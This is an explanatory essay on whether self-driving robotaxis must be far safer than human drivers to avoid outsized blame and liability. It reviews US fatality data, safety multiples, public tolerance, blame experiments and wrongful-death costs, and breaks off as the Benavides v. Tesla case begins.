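# Why self-driving cars may have to be far safer than human drivers when a company answers for the deaths

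## Deaths caused by human drivers and deaths caused by a company's vehicles

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle (AV), drives without a human supervisor. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers in a company's fleet. Waymo runs the best-known robotaxi service in the United States, and Tesla has started its own in Texas. The main public argument for these vehicles is safety, since software does not get drunk, tired or distracted the way human drivers do.

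A common worry about that argument is that one company would be blamed for many deaths. Crashes involving human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but responsibility is spread across tens of thousands of separate people, nearly all of whom will never be in another fatal crash. When a company's vehicles do the driving, the same defendant is responsible for every death they cause, and it has money, a well-known name and a permit that officials can suspend.

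In its strongest form, the claim is that the public reacts to deaths for which it can hold somebody responsible, especially a large company, rather than to total road deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, or even twice as safe, would therefore face lawsuits, investigations and suspensions on a scale that no group of motorists has ever faced. A company's cars might have to be ten or a hundred times safer before the deaths they caused drew no more anger and cost no more money than the deaths human drivers would have caused. Until then, people would keep dying in ordinary crashes that a merely good self-driving car would have avoided.

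### How many people die on the roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, about 100 a day, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. That is 6.7 per cent fewer than the 39,254 who died in 2024, and well below the 42,721 of 2022. Deaths kept falling in early 2026, and the next edition of the *Early Estimate* puts them at about 7,770 from January to March, against 8,120 in the same months of 2025. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, by the National Safety Council, a non-profit that keeps its own count, reports a smaller drop of 2 per cent over the first half of the year.

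Safety researchers usually use the fatality rate, which is the number of deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. In 2025 it was 1.10. A motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 7,600 years to cover the average distance per death. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year at the same rate would have eleven deaths every year.

The worldwide toll is far larger. Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, put it at 1.2 million deaths a year in his introduction to *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016). That figure is a decade old, though Musk still uses a round figure of one million in his reasoning.

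### Who drives a robotaxi

When nobody is at the wheel, the law still needs to identify the driver. In February 2016, NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, wrote to Google that for the design the company had described, the agency would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" rather than any of the occupants, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*. He was interpreting federal vehicle standards, and his answer did not settle who pays after a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles now defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, whether or not anyone is in the driver's seat.

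Responsibility for traffic tickets took longer to settle. California police could issue a moving violation only to a licensed person, so they could not ticket a driverless car. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a recent state law lets them issue the violation to the vehicle's manufacturer.

A driver-assistance system differs from a robotaxi because a human supervises while it steers and brakes, and that human remains the driver. Gill Pratt, then head of Toyota Research Institute, explained the difference in *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), using the five-level scale of the engineering society SAE International. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the person may have only a second or two to take over. At Level 4, the car needs no human help but works only within limits, such as a certain district or good weather. Robotaxis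 are Level 4. Pratt also warned that the less often a driver has to take over from a Level 2 system, the more the driver may over-trust it.

When a car using driver assistance crashes, either the person who should have been watching or the company that made the software may be to blame. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Plaintiffs who sue over it argue that the software made a mistake a reasonable driver would not have made, or that Tesla's marketing led people to rely on it too much, according to Electrek's *Musk falsely claims Tesla FSD is 10X safer than humans* (2026).

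Nobody expects a robotaxi passenger to watch the road. This changes the number of attributable deaths, meaning deaths for which the law or the public holds a particular person or company responsible, even if the number of crashes stays the same. If a man falls asleep at the wheel and dies when his car hits a tree, his family has nobody but him to blame. If he dies asleep in the back of a robotaxi that hits the same tree, his family will blame the company.

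### The safety multiple

Comparisons of AVs with human drivers usually use the safety multiple, which is the human crash or death rate divided by the AV rate. If the human rate were 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a little above the current one, a fleet with a multiple of 10 would have a rate of 0.12. The table applies several multiples to the 2025 figures, as if AVs had driven every mile driven in the United States that year.

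| Safety multiple | Deaths per 100 million miles | US deaths in a year | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 36,640 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 18,320 | 18,320 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 7,328 | 29,312 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3,664 | 32,976 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 366 | 36,274 |

Most of the benefit comes early. The step from 1 to 2 avoids more than 18,000 deaths a year, while the step from 10 to 100 avoids about 3,300. This is why a demand for a very high multiple can be expensive in lives, if meeting it means waiting. (The table exaggerates the speed of any change. Pratt expected it to take decades before a significant share of American cars could drive themselves.)

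The reliability of a safety multiple depends on its human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. In March 2018, after a fatal crash of a Model X with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, Tesla published a comparison that CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018) reproduced. It gave one death per 86 million miles for all American vehicles and one per 320 million miles for Teslas with Autopilot hardware, a multiple of 3.7. But the second figure included miles driven without Autopilot engaged, so it mostly reflects Teslas and the people who buy them.

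Electrek lists similar faults in Tesla's later comparisons. Drivers use the software mainly on highways, which are the safest roads per mile. The cars are newer than average, and their owners are older and richer. Tesla also counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar restraint, but compares them with a national figure that includes any crash reported by police. All of these make the software look safer relative to human drivers. Waymo, by contrast, publishes comparisons with human drivers on the same roads.

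### Victims with names and survivors without

Suppose a fleet with a multiple of 10 had driven all those miles in 2025. It would have killed 3,664 identifiable people, and many of their families would have hired lawyers. Nearly 33,000 other people would be alive who would otherwise have died. Each would be a statistical life saved, meaning that lower risk prevented a death but nobody can say whose. Because the people saved could not know it, they would not testify at hearings or write to newspapers about it.

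Tesla made this point in its 2018 statement, which said that people hear only about the accidents that happen. Musk (2016) had already argued in *Master Plan, Part Deux* that Autopilot, used correctly, was safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be wrong to delay it "simply for fear of bad press or some mercantile calculation of legal liability". In the same post he set the goal of a self-driving capability ten times safer than manual driving. At a Tesla event in 2022 he rejected waiting even until the technology was three times safer than human drivers. He argued that once a company believes its automation reduces injury and death, it has a duty to release it, even though it will be sued.

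Elon Musk posted his best-known version of this argument in April 2026. He wrote that even if safety improved tenfold and 90 per cent of the world's road deaths were prevented, "Tesla will still get sued for the 10% who did die." He added that most of the 90 per cent would never know Tesla had saved them. In *Elon Musk reveals unfortunate truth of Tesla Full Self-Driving development*, Teslarati, a news site that follows the company closely, interpreted the post as a frank admission about how society sees safety technology.

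Electrek took it as an evasion, and its criticism is hard to answer on one point. Musk's arithmetic treats the tenth who still die as people the software could not save. Some would be, but others would be people whom a human driver would never have hit, and who died because the software failed to recognise a stationary object or braked for nothing. A fleet can have a multiple of 10 with very few deaths of this second kind or with a great many. The national total does not answer the complaint of a family whose daughter died in a crash that any ordinary driver would have avoided. Tesla has also not published data to support a multiple of 10, and the product in question still has a human driver.

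### Predictions about what the public will accept

Pratt had put the question to the Las Vegas audience in January 2017 in almost its present form. About 35,000 people had died on American roads the year before, and he asked whether the country would accept as many deaths caused by machines if it also got more convenience and less traffic. He thought that, rationally, perhaps it should, but he doubted that it would. He was still doubtful when he supposed that the cars were twice as safe and 17,500 people died, because people had historically shown "nearly zero-tolerance for injury or death caused by flaws in a machine". This was an engineer's hunch, for which he gave no evidence, though his employer had every reason to get the answer right. He admitted that nobody yet knew how safe was safe enough.

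Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana gave the opposite forecast in October 2025. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco, the journalist Kristen Korosec asked her to imagine that robotaxis had reduced overall road deaths, but that a Waymo was then directly involved in a fatal crash. Korosec asked whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot. "I think that society will," Mawakana answered, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was to make sure society held companies to a high enough bar. She said people at Waymo talk about when such a crash will happen and plan for it. The Daily Dot also reports her saying that the company worries about those days.

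Witherite Law Group, a personal-injury firm and so hardly a neutral party, replied with *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*. Its founder, Amy Witherite, found it "deeply disturbing" that a business would treat human death as an acceptable cost of innovation. She did not mention the premise of Korosec's question, that fewer people were dying. Her reply also suggests the kind of reaction a company can expect when it talks publicly about accepting deaths. Mawakana was predicting the public's tolerance of her own product, and she was asked about only one death, so she did not say how many would be too many.

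### The machine, the company and the concentration of deaths

These people were talking about different things. Pratt spoke of flaws in a machine and did not mention courts, while Musk spoke of being sued. Korosec asked about a robot, and Mawakana answered for a company. The claim that AVs must be far safer than people combines three features of a robotaxi death that can occur separately: a machine causes it, a company answers for it, and the company can be sued.

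People may mind a death more when software was driving, whoever owns the software. If so, a city that ran its own driverless buses would face this reaction even with no private company involved.

Another difference is that a company is responsible for the death, which was true of some road deaths long before AVs existed. If a haulage firm's employee runs someone over on the job, the family can sue the firm, and no software is involved. If a jury makes the firm pay more than a private motorist who did the same thing, it does so because the firm is a company.

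A company's deaths are also concentrated on one party. The fleet that covers a billion miles a year would have about one death a year even if it were 10 times safer than human drivers. It would be in the news for killing someone every year, despite having a far better record than the drivers around it. Its cars also share software, so a fault in one may be present in all of them, and officials can treat one crash as evidence about the whole fleet. After a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation that covered an estimated 3,067 vehicles. In November, a single state order took the company off California's freeways (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). No official can do that to human drivers as a class, and it would make little sense, since one motorist's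 mistake is weak evidence about the next.

In practice the three usually occur together. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. CBS News' headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), identifies only the second vehicle by brand. Perhaps the editors named Waymo because a large company was involved, or perhaps because driverless cars are still news; the headline supports both explanations equally.

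Better evidence can separate the effects of the machine, the company and concentration, and research on blame, money, regulation and public opinion is most useful when sorted by which effect it measures. An experiment that describes the same crash twice, once with a human driver and once with software, measures the effect of the machine. Comparing what a firm and a private person pay for the same kind of death measures the effect of the company, provided that both had human drivers. The effect of concentration is harder to isolate because the clearest cases, in which officials stop a whole fleet after one crash, have so far also involved machines and companies. If survey respondents are asked how safe a "self-driving car" must be but aren't told who owns it or who would pay for its crashes, their answers probably reflect little besides the effect of the machine.

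## Whom people blame when a self-driving car causes harm

### One taxi accident, with and without a driver

Judges decide some injury cases themselves and shape the law that juries apply in the rest. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave short written cases to 967 trial judges at judicial education conferences in the United States and Canada. In each case, a taxi hit a pedestrian because of glare from a mirrored building. About half of the judges read that the glare had fooled a human driver, and the others read that it had fooled the sensors of a self-driving taxi. The self-driving version added that self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates.

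In one case, 531 judges divided the fault between a taxi and a jaywalking pedestrian who had glanced at her phone. She had a badly sprained ankle, bruises and cuts. On average, the judges put 52 per cent of the fault on the taxi when it was self-driving and 43 per cent when it had a human driver. This gap can determine whether the pedestrian recovers anything, because in these judges' states a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault gets nothing. With the self-driving taxi, 67 per cent of the judges would have let her recover some money, compared with 51 per cent with the human driver.

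Some judges read about a driver with a name, and the name also affected how much blame they assigned. They gave "Brad" 39 per cent of the fault, "DeShawn" 43 per cent and "Bonnie" 47 per cent. Bonnie's share was statistically indistinguishable from the self-driving car's. Judges did penalise the car for being a machine, but the effect was comparable in size to those of their other prejudices.

The other 436 judges set damages in a case where the pedestrian was in a crosswalk, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and both sides had settled the medical bills and lost wages. The judges only had to decide how much to award for the pain and suffering from a severe concussion and lasting memory problems. They awarded an average of $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both versions, so the difference in averages came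 from the extremes. Only 6 per cent of judges awarded nothing when the car drove itself, compared with 13 per cent when a person drove. Awards of a million dollars or more were also more common against the self-driving taxi (13 per cent against 9), though that gap could be due to chance. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many of them complained that they had too little information.

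The reaction also depended on politics. Republican judges awarded an average of $365,000 against the self-driving taxi and $172,000 against the human driver, while Democratic judges awarded $430,000 and $409,000, respectively.

The same taxi company was the defendant in both versions, so neither its wealth nor its corporate status can explain the gap. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing a human driver with software. The defendant being a company may still have contributed slightly to the gap, because a judge can blame a human driver and see the company as merely paying for its employee. When software drives, there is no employee to blame.

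Rachlinski and Wistrich call the result a bias, but they accept that the judges may have had a reason for the difference in fault. A human driver can hit somebody after a moment's inattention, whereas a self-driving car's failure may mean that a team of engineers tested it badly. This reasoning explains the difference in damages less well, since the concussion was the same. The judges may have pictured a harder impact from the self-driving car, because human drivers often brake at the last moment, or they may have used compensation to punish.

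If the differences in fault and in damages both carried over to real cases, and multiplied together, a taxi company would pay about 56 per cent more per accident for its self-driving cars than for its human drivers. A fleet with a safety multiple of 1.6 would have few enough accidents to offset the extra cost. That multiple is only a rough indication, because the cases involved injuries rather than deaths and judges may decide differently from juries, but it is far below ten or a hundred.

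### Why people expect more of the machine

Most experiments find that ordinary people judge self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers. In *Machines versus humans* (2019), Liu, Du and Xu described crashes involving self-driving or human-driven cars. As Rachlinski and Wistrich summarise the results, participants felt more negative about the self-driving crashes and therefore rated them as more serious, even when both versions ended in a death. Participants also assigned more responsibility to the automated system when a third party had caused the crash. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found more blame for automated drivers in two further studies. All of these studies tested how people judge the machine itself.

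The most informative work on the reasons comes from Cardiff University. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents in words and pictures. In one, a child runs out from between parked cars, and the vehicle swerves and hits one of the cars. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced human with an impeccable safety record, and half that it was an advanced computer system with an equally impeccable record.

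Participants blamed the computer more than the human in five of the six incidents. In the sixth, passengers who had just got off a stationary bus stepped out from in front of it as the car went round, and participants blamed the human driver more. Zhang and colleagues suspected that participants expected a person, but not a computer, to guess that passengers might cross the road.

They tested this with another 200 people and two versions of each incident. In one, a pedestrian stood facing the road and looked both ways before stepping out. In the other, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. Participants blamed the computer more when there was little warning of the danger, and the human more when the warning signs were strong. The effect was small and the evidence only moderately strong (p = .032), but it fits the idea that people blame a driver for failing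 at what they expect it to be good at, which is reacting fast for a computer and using common sense for a human.

The machine effect was also modest in the six incidents. *The Blame Game*, an earlier report by Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues on the same 206 people, found that the average difference across all the incidents fell just short of statistical significance (p = .075), partly because the bus incident showed the opposite effect. Participants blamed the computer more only when there was a collision, not after a near miss.

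Franklin and colleagues had looked for a similar effect but did not find one. When they made the driving situation more difficult, blame fell by about the same amount for humans and machines. Zhang and colleagues reply that difficulty is too crude a measure, because thick traffic, poor visibility and an unpredictable pedestrian are difficult in different ways.

Two papers from 2026 describe cases in which people are especially unforgiving of AVs. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues asked participants to judge discretionary manoeuvres meant to avoid a danger or keep traffic moving, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. When the manoeuvre was illegal, people blamed an AV more than a human driver for it. When it was legal, the result depended on how urgent the situation was. In *Not All Mistakes Are Judged Alike*, Joo, Lee-Won and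 Kim found that people were more tolerant of a minor error by a human driver than of one by an automated system. A robotaxi company therefore can't assume that the public will tolerate its cars' small mistakes as readily as those of human drivers.

People may hold the maker liable even when its car did nothing wrong. De Freitas and colleagues asked about accidents in which the AV was not at fault, and *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, published by PAVE, a campaign for public education about AVs, summarises their explanation. People are struck that the person inside was not in control, and they imagine that person driving and avoiding the crash, even though another driver caused it. They conclude that the technology stopped the person from protecting himself, so they blame the firm that made it. People who distrust AVs are more likely to reason like this.

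The participants judged AV firms more liable than either the makers or the drivers of human-driven cars. Comparing AV firms with the makers of human-driven cars measures the effect of the machine, since both are companies. Comparing an AV firm with a human driver can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the company. Better software reduces the crashes that a robotaxi fleet causes, but it can do much less about other people's driving, and the fleet may get some of the blame for that as well.

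If blame depends on what people think a machine can do, a company that convinces the public that its cars are ten times safer than human drivers may also convince people that each remaining crash was avoidable. The company would then be blamed more for each crash, even though it had fewer of them.

### When a human and a machine share the driving

People blame a machine less when there is also a human to blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) ran three online studies in which a total of 2,538 Americans judged stories about a car that killed one or more pedestrians. Many of the cars had a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to watch and correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Answers to the two questions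 were so similar that the researchers combined them.

In some stories, the main driver was safely on course when the second driver took over and steered into a pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver heavily whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, both drivers were at fault because the main driver failed to swerve and the second driver failed to step in. Participants then consistently blamed the human more than the machine. The table gives the ratings for this kind of failure in the second study, which also included an ordinary car and a fully autonomous one.

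| Who was driving | Rating for the human in the car | Rating for the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

A machine driving alone got almost exactly the same rating as a human driving alone. The machine's rating fell by 16 points when a human monitored it and by 27 when it monitored a human, while the human's rating hardly fell in either case. The presence of a second driver does not by itself explain the machine's lower ratings, because in another of the studies two machine drivers in the same car each got about 68 points.

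Awad and colleagues point to the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016. Neither the software nor the driver detected the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. Press coverage focused on the driver, and a rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. The researchers therefore worry that the public will react too little to faults in driver-assistance systems, and that juries will fail to hold carmakers liable.

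The judges were harder on the machine, but they were comparing the fault of a taxi and a pedestrian, not of a machine and the human supervising it. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that both results come from a high opinion of the machine. If people think the software is the better driver, a human who overrides it or fails to use it properly looks foolish. For the same reason, software that hits somebody on its own has failed to do what people expected of it.

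This explanation does not resolve one disagreement between the studies. Awad and colleagues found equal blame for humans and machines that drove alone, but the judges put more fault on the machine, and in five of the six incidents in the Cardiff study the average blame was higher for the computer than for the human. In the stories that Awad and colleagues used, the driver could have avoided the pedestrian without hitting anybody else and did not. That is a plain mistake for any driver, so the stories may have left less room for opinion. It is much less clear what a good driver would have done about a sudden glare or a child running out from between parked cars, so expectations of the driver can make more difference. Awad and colleagues also combined answers about the car with answers about the company that made it, which could hide a difference between the two. Another study also found no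 difference, so the tendency to blame the machine more is common but not universal. Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) gave people a fictional newspaper article about a fatal crash, and according to Rachlinski and Wistrich the readers blamed a human driver and an autonomous one equally.

Liu and Du got a result closer to the judges' in four experiments on cars with shared control, in which either the automation or the human driver caused a crash. Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver, and thought the victim should get more compensation when the automation was at fault. They also rated crashes caused by the automation as more severe and less acceptable, whether the victim was injured or killed. This fits with Awad and colleagues' result in one respect,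 since only one driver, human or automated, was at fault in each crash, so the blame wasn't split between two drivers.

But the comparison was not quite fair. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the stories described the automation's failure as a "malfunction" and the human's as "inattentiveness". Some of the extra blame may have come from this wording, because a malfunction suggests a defective product, while everyone knows what it is to be inattentive. The experiments mainly tested how people blame the machine, although participants could also blame the manufacturer.

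A human supervisor thus helps protect a company from blame. The company loses that protection when it removes the supervisor to turn its driver-assistance system into a robotaxi service.

People place some blame on the occupants of a self-driving car. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged the owner of a private driverless car, a robotaxi passenger or an ordinary taxi passenger, none of whom could control the vehicle, after identical injuries to a pedestrian. Participants held the first two more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger because they expected anyone who uses a driverless car to foresee what might happen.

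Professional duties may also affect who gets blamed. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if an autonomous ambulance crashed. For non-emergency driving, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. The survey was tiny and included no comparison with a human-driven ambulance, but it suggests that workers may be blamed for a machine's driving even when their job is to look after a patient.

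### When the defendant is a company

Hans and Ermann (1989), in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, had mock jurors judge the same conduct by either a corporation or a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that the jurors held the corporation liable for more parts of the claim. Since only the defendant's identity changed, the difference can be attributed to the defendant being a corporation.

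MacCoun (1996) found that mock jurors treated a corporation more harshly than a wealthy person, and that wealth by itself made little difference. This is evidence against the usual explanation, which lawyers call the deep-pockets effect, that juries make companies pay because companies can afford to. Hans and Ermann's comparison can't test that explanation, since people assume that a corporation has more money than an individual. MacCoun separated wealth from corporate status by including wealthy individuals among the defendants.

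Hans's later research supports him. As summarised in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), she concluded that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and she found no support for a simple deep-pockets effect. She also found that jurors were more suspicious of the injured people who brought the claims, which ought to help corporate defendants.

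If juries reacted only to a defendant's money, a small robotaxi company with little money would have less to fear than a large one, and a rich motorist would have as much to fear as an equally rich company. If they react to the defendant being a corporation, a company of any size faces a stricter standard than a motorist, and its lawyers would gain little from arguing that it could barely afford to pay.

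The higher standards people apply to companies and to machines may overlap. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argued that people may forgive a driver's bad split-second decision but not a programmer's, because programmers have time to get it right. People might also expect a company to have time, expertise and the chance to test. If jurors have already raised their standard because software was driving, they may not raise it much further on learning that a corporation wrote the software.

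Technology can even reduce the blame a company receives. Naquin and Kurtzberg (2004), whom Rachlinski and Wistrich cite as a contrary result, compared organisational accidents caused by human behaviour with those caused by technical failure. People held the organisation less accountable when the technology had failed. It would therefore be unsafe to add the extra blame for a machine found in one experiment to the extra blame for a company found in another.

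Pöllänen, Read and colleagues (2020), in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, asked 396 people how much they blamed the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government for collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, people put little blame on its user and a great deal on the manufacturer and the government. More automation thus brought more blame for the company, but the study changed the roles of the machine and the company together, so it can't separate their effects. The blame for government suggests that a city running its own driverless buses would also be blamed for crashes.

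People who blame the software do not always transfer that blame to the company behind it. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors stories of harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors could divide fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

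A chatbot's user writes the request, while a robotaxi passenger does little more than give a destination, so the company would probably take more of the blame for a car crash than for harm involving a chatbot. The injured person could still lose out in some cases. For example, jurors who would have liked to put some of the fault on the machine could easily put it on a jaywalking pedestrian, like the one in the judges' case.

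Even so, lawyers expect trouble for AV makers. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, reviewed earlier product liability cases about vehicles and concluded that manufacturers are right to worry. Their conclusion is a legal forecast, not a measurement of blame, and verdicts and settlements are better evidence of what companies pay.

### Varying the machine and the company separately

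The largest recent experiment, from South Korea, is again about the machine. In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho and colleagues (2026) registered a trial with 6,200 adults. Each participant watches animated videos of six night-time accidents, drawn from a set of 30, and acts as a judge, dividing the responsibility and setting an amount for pain and suffering. The defendant's vehicle is either human-driven or fully autonomous.

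The trial should help with the question of expectations, because its stories also vary whether the AV avoids accidents better than a human driver or only about as well, and whether it has the latest infrared camera. If participants judge the better cars more harshly, a reputation for safety does increase blame. The researchers replaced the legal terms with everyday language for 2,000 of the participants, to see whether people judge AVs differently when they think of the matter as a lawsuit.

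The researchers finished collecting data in March 2026, but their registry entry gives no results. Their pilot study of 300 people found some bias against AVs in how people divided fault, but none in damages. The American judges' bias was also easier to see in fault than in damages.

The Korean participants saw each party's personal characteristics and occupation, so the defendant appeared to be an individual whether or not the car drove itself. Rachlinski and Wistrich's defendant was always a taxi company. Together the two experiments cover individual and company defendants, with both human-driven and self-driving cars, but neither compares all four combinations.

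| | A private person answers for the crash | A company answers for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| A human drives | A motorist in her own car | A taxi firm's employee |
| Software drives | The owner of a private AV | A robotaxi company |

Comparing the Korean and American results will not fill the gap. The participants, legal systems, accidents and injuries all differ, and any of these could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the company. Nguyen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people attributed similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. But it treated these as three separate culprits, whereas a robotaxi crash involves an organisation and a machine at once.

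The missing experiment would describe the same fatal crash to four groups of people, one for each situation in the table, and tell all of them that the defendant had the same money and insurance. Comparing the motorist with the taxi firm would isolate the effect of the company, and comparing the motorist with the private AV would isolate the effect of the machine. The robotaxi group's answers would then show whether the two effects add up, reinforce each other or largely overlap. If they overlap, the robotaxi company would get little more blame than the taxi firm. If they reinforce each other, it would get more blame than either Rachlinski and Wistrich's result or the research on corporate defendants suggests.

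Testing the effect of concentration would require one more variation, since all of these experiments ask people to judge accidents one at a time. Some participants could read that the same fleet had killed three other people that year, and others that three unconnected motorists had killed one person each. Both groups should also learn how many miles the vehicles had driven, because otherwise participants might punish the fleet for its earlier deaths only because they took those deaths as evidence that its cars were dangerous.

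## What a death costs a driver and what it costs a company

Experiments with hypothetical crashes show how people assign blame, but not how much a bereaved family collects. That amount depends on what the family can prove and whether the party at fault has any money.

### A claim against an ordinary driver

Suppose a woman in Texas looks down at her phone, runs a red light and kills a man on a crossing. His wife, children and parents can bring a wrongful-death claim for their own loss, as the injury firm Reyes Law explains. His estate can add a survival claim, which is the injury claim he could have brought himself if he had lived. They must prove negligence, meaning that the driver failed to take reasonable care and so caused the death, which is fairly easy because she was looking at her phone.

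Her insurer then investigates, pays for her lawyer if the family sues, and covers the damages up to the limit of her policy. Texas requires her to carry only $30,000 of coverage for one person's death. California's minimum is the same, up from $15,000 before January 2025. If she bought only the minimum, the insurer will offer at most $30,000, however strong the family's case is.

The family could pursue her own property for the rest, though there is seldom much to take. The median American household had a net worth of $69,000 in 2011, according to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith's *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), and the law shelters much of that from such claims. About one motorist in eight had no insurance in 2012. Smith compares these sums with the roughly $9 million that the federal government estimates a road death costs society, mostly for the lost years of life.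 He adds that many families with good claims never sue, because the driver could not pay.

### The same claim against a robotaxi company

If a robotaxi ran the light, the family could sue the company for negligence in how it tested or operated its cars. They could also bring a product liability claim, which holds a maker responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Marchant and Bazzi write that in most states a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. They expect courts to treat a traffic violation as good evidence of a defect, even when nobody can say which part of the software failed.

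A fleet ten times safer than human drivers should face far fewer claims, but its record might not help the company much in defending any one of them. General Motors once argued that its pickups, which had fuel tanks on their sides, were safer overall than rivals with tanks at the rear. Juries considered only the side impacts in the cases before them, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. But Marchant and Bazzi also cite another scholar, Mark Geistfeld, who thinks courts would find a self-driving car reasonably safe if tests showed it to be at least twice as safe as human drivers.

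The lawsuit also gives the family's lawyers access to the company's engineering records. A careless driver may leave little evidence beyond a phone record, but a robotaxi company has video, sensor data, test results and years of internal discussion about risk. Companies do not always hand these over willingly. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman asked a Florida court to punish Tesla because, they say, it repeatedly refused to produce records of underbody impact tests.

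A company's old documents can greatly increase the damages it has to pay. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to people who had suffered severe burns when a speeding drunk driver hit their car from behind. All but about $100 million was punitive damages. Marchant and Bazzi explain that the company had rejected a safer fuel tank costing $8.59 more per vehicle, and that jurors saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed costs against benefits. There was no evidence that the company had ever used the memo. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2 billion. In one experiment, mock jurors punished companies more if the companies had done a cost-benefit analysis, and still more if the analysis had put a higher value on human life. An AV company can hardly avoid writing such documents, because it must decide when its software is safe enough to release.

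Finally, a family that wins against a large AV company can expect to collect the whole judgment. California requires AV operators to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The larger operators have far more. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to DK Law, another law firm.

Public records show roughly how the cost of a death differs between a driver and a company. Smith drew the figures below from a legal database of American cases between 2006 and 2015.

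| Type of death claim | Trials won by the defendant | Median published settlement | Median award when the family won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent driving | 38% | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Defective vehicle | 64% | $700,000 | $5 million |

The median settlement paid by vehicle makers was 1.75 times that paid by negligent drivers, and the median award against them was 2.5 times as large, but vehicle makers also won far more of their trials. These are decade-old medians of published cases, so they are only a substitute for the average payment on a fatal claim. They also understate the gap, because the cases against drivers include some in which an employer was paying and leave out families who accepted a small policy limit without suing. Most of a $2 million award against a motorist with $30,000 of insurance is also uncollectable.

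### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known recent award is much larger and followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

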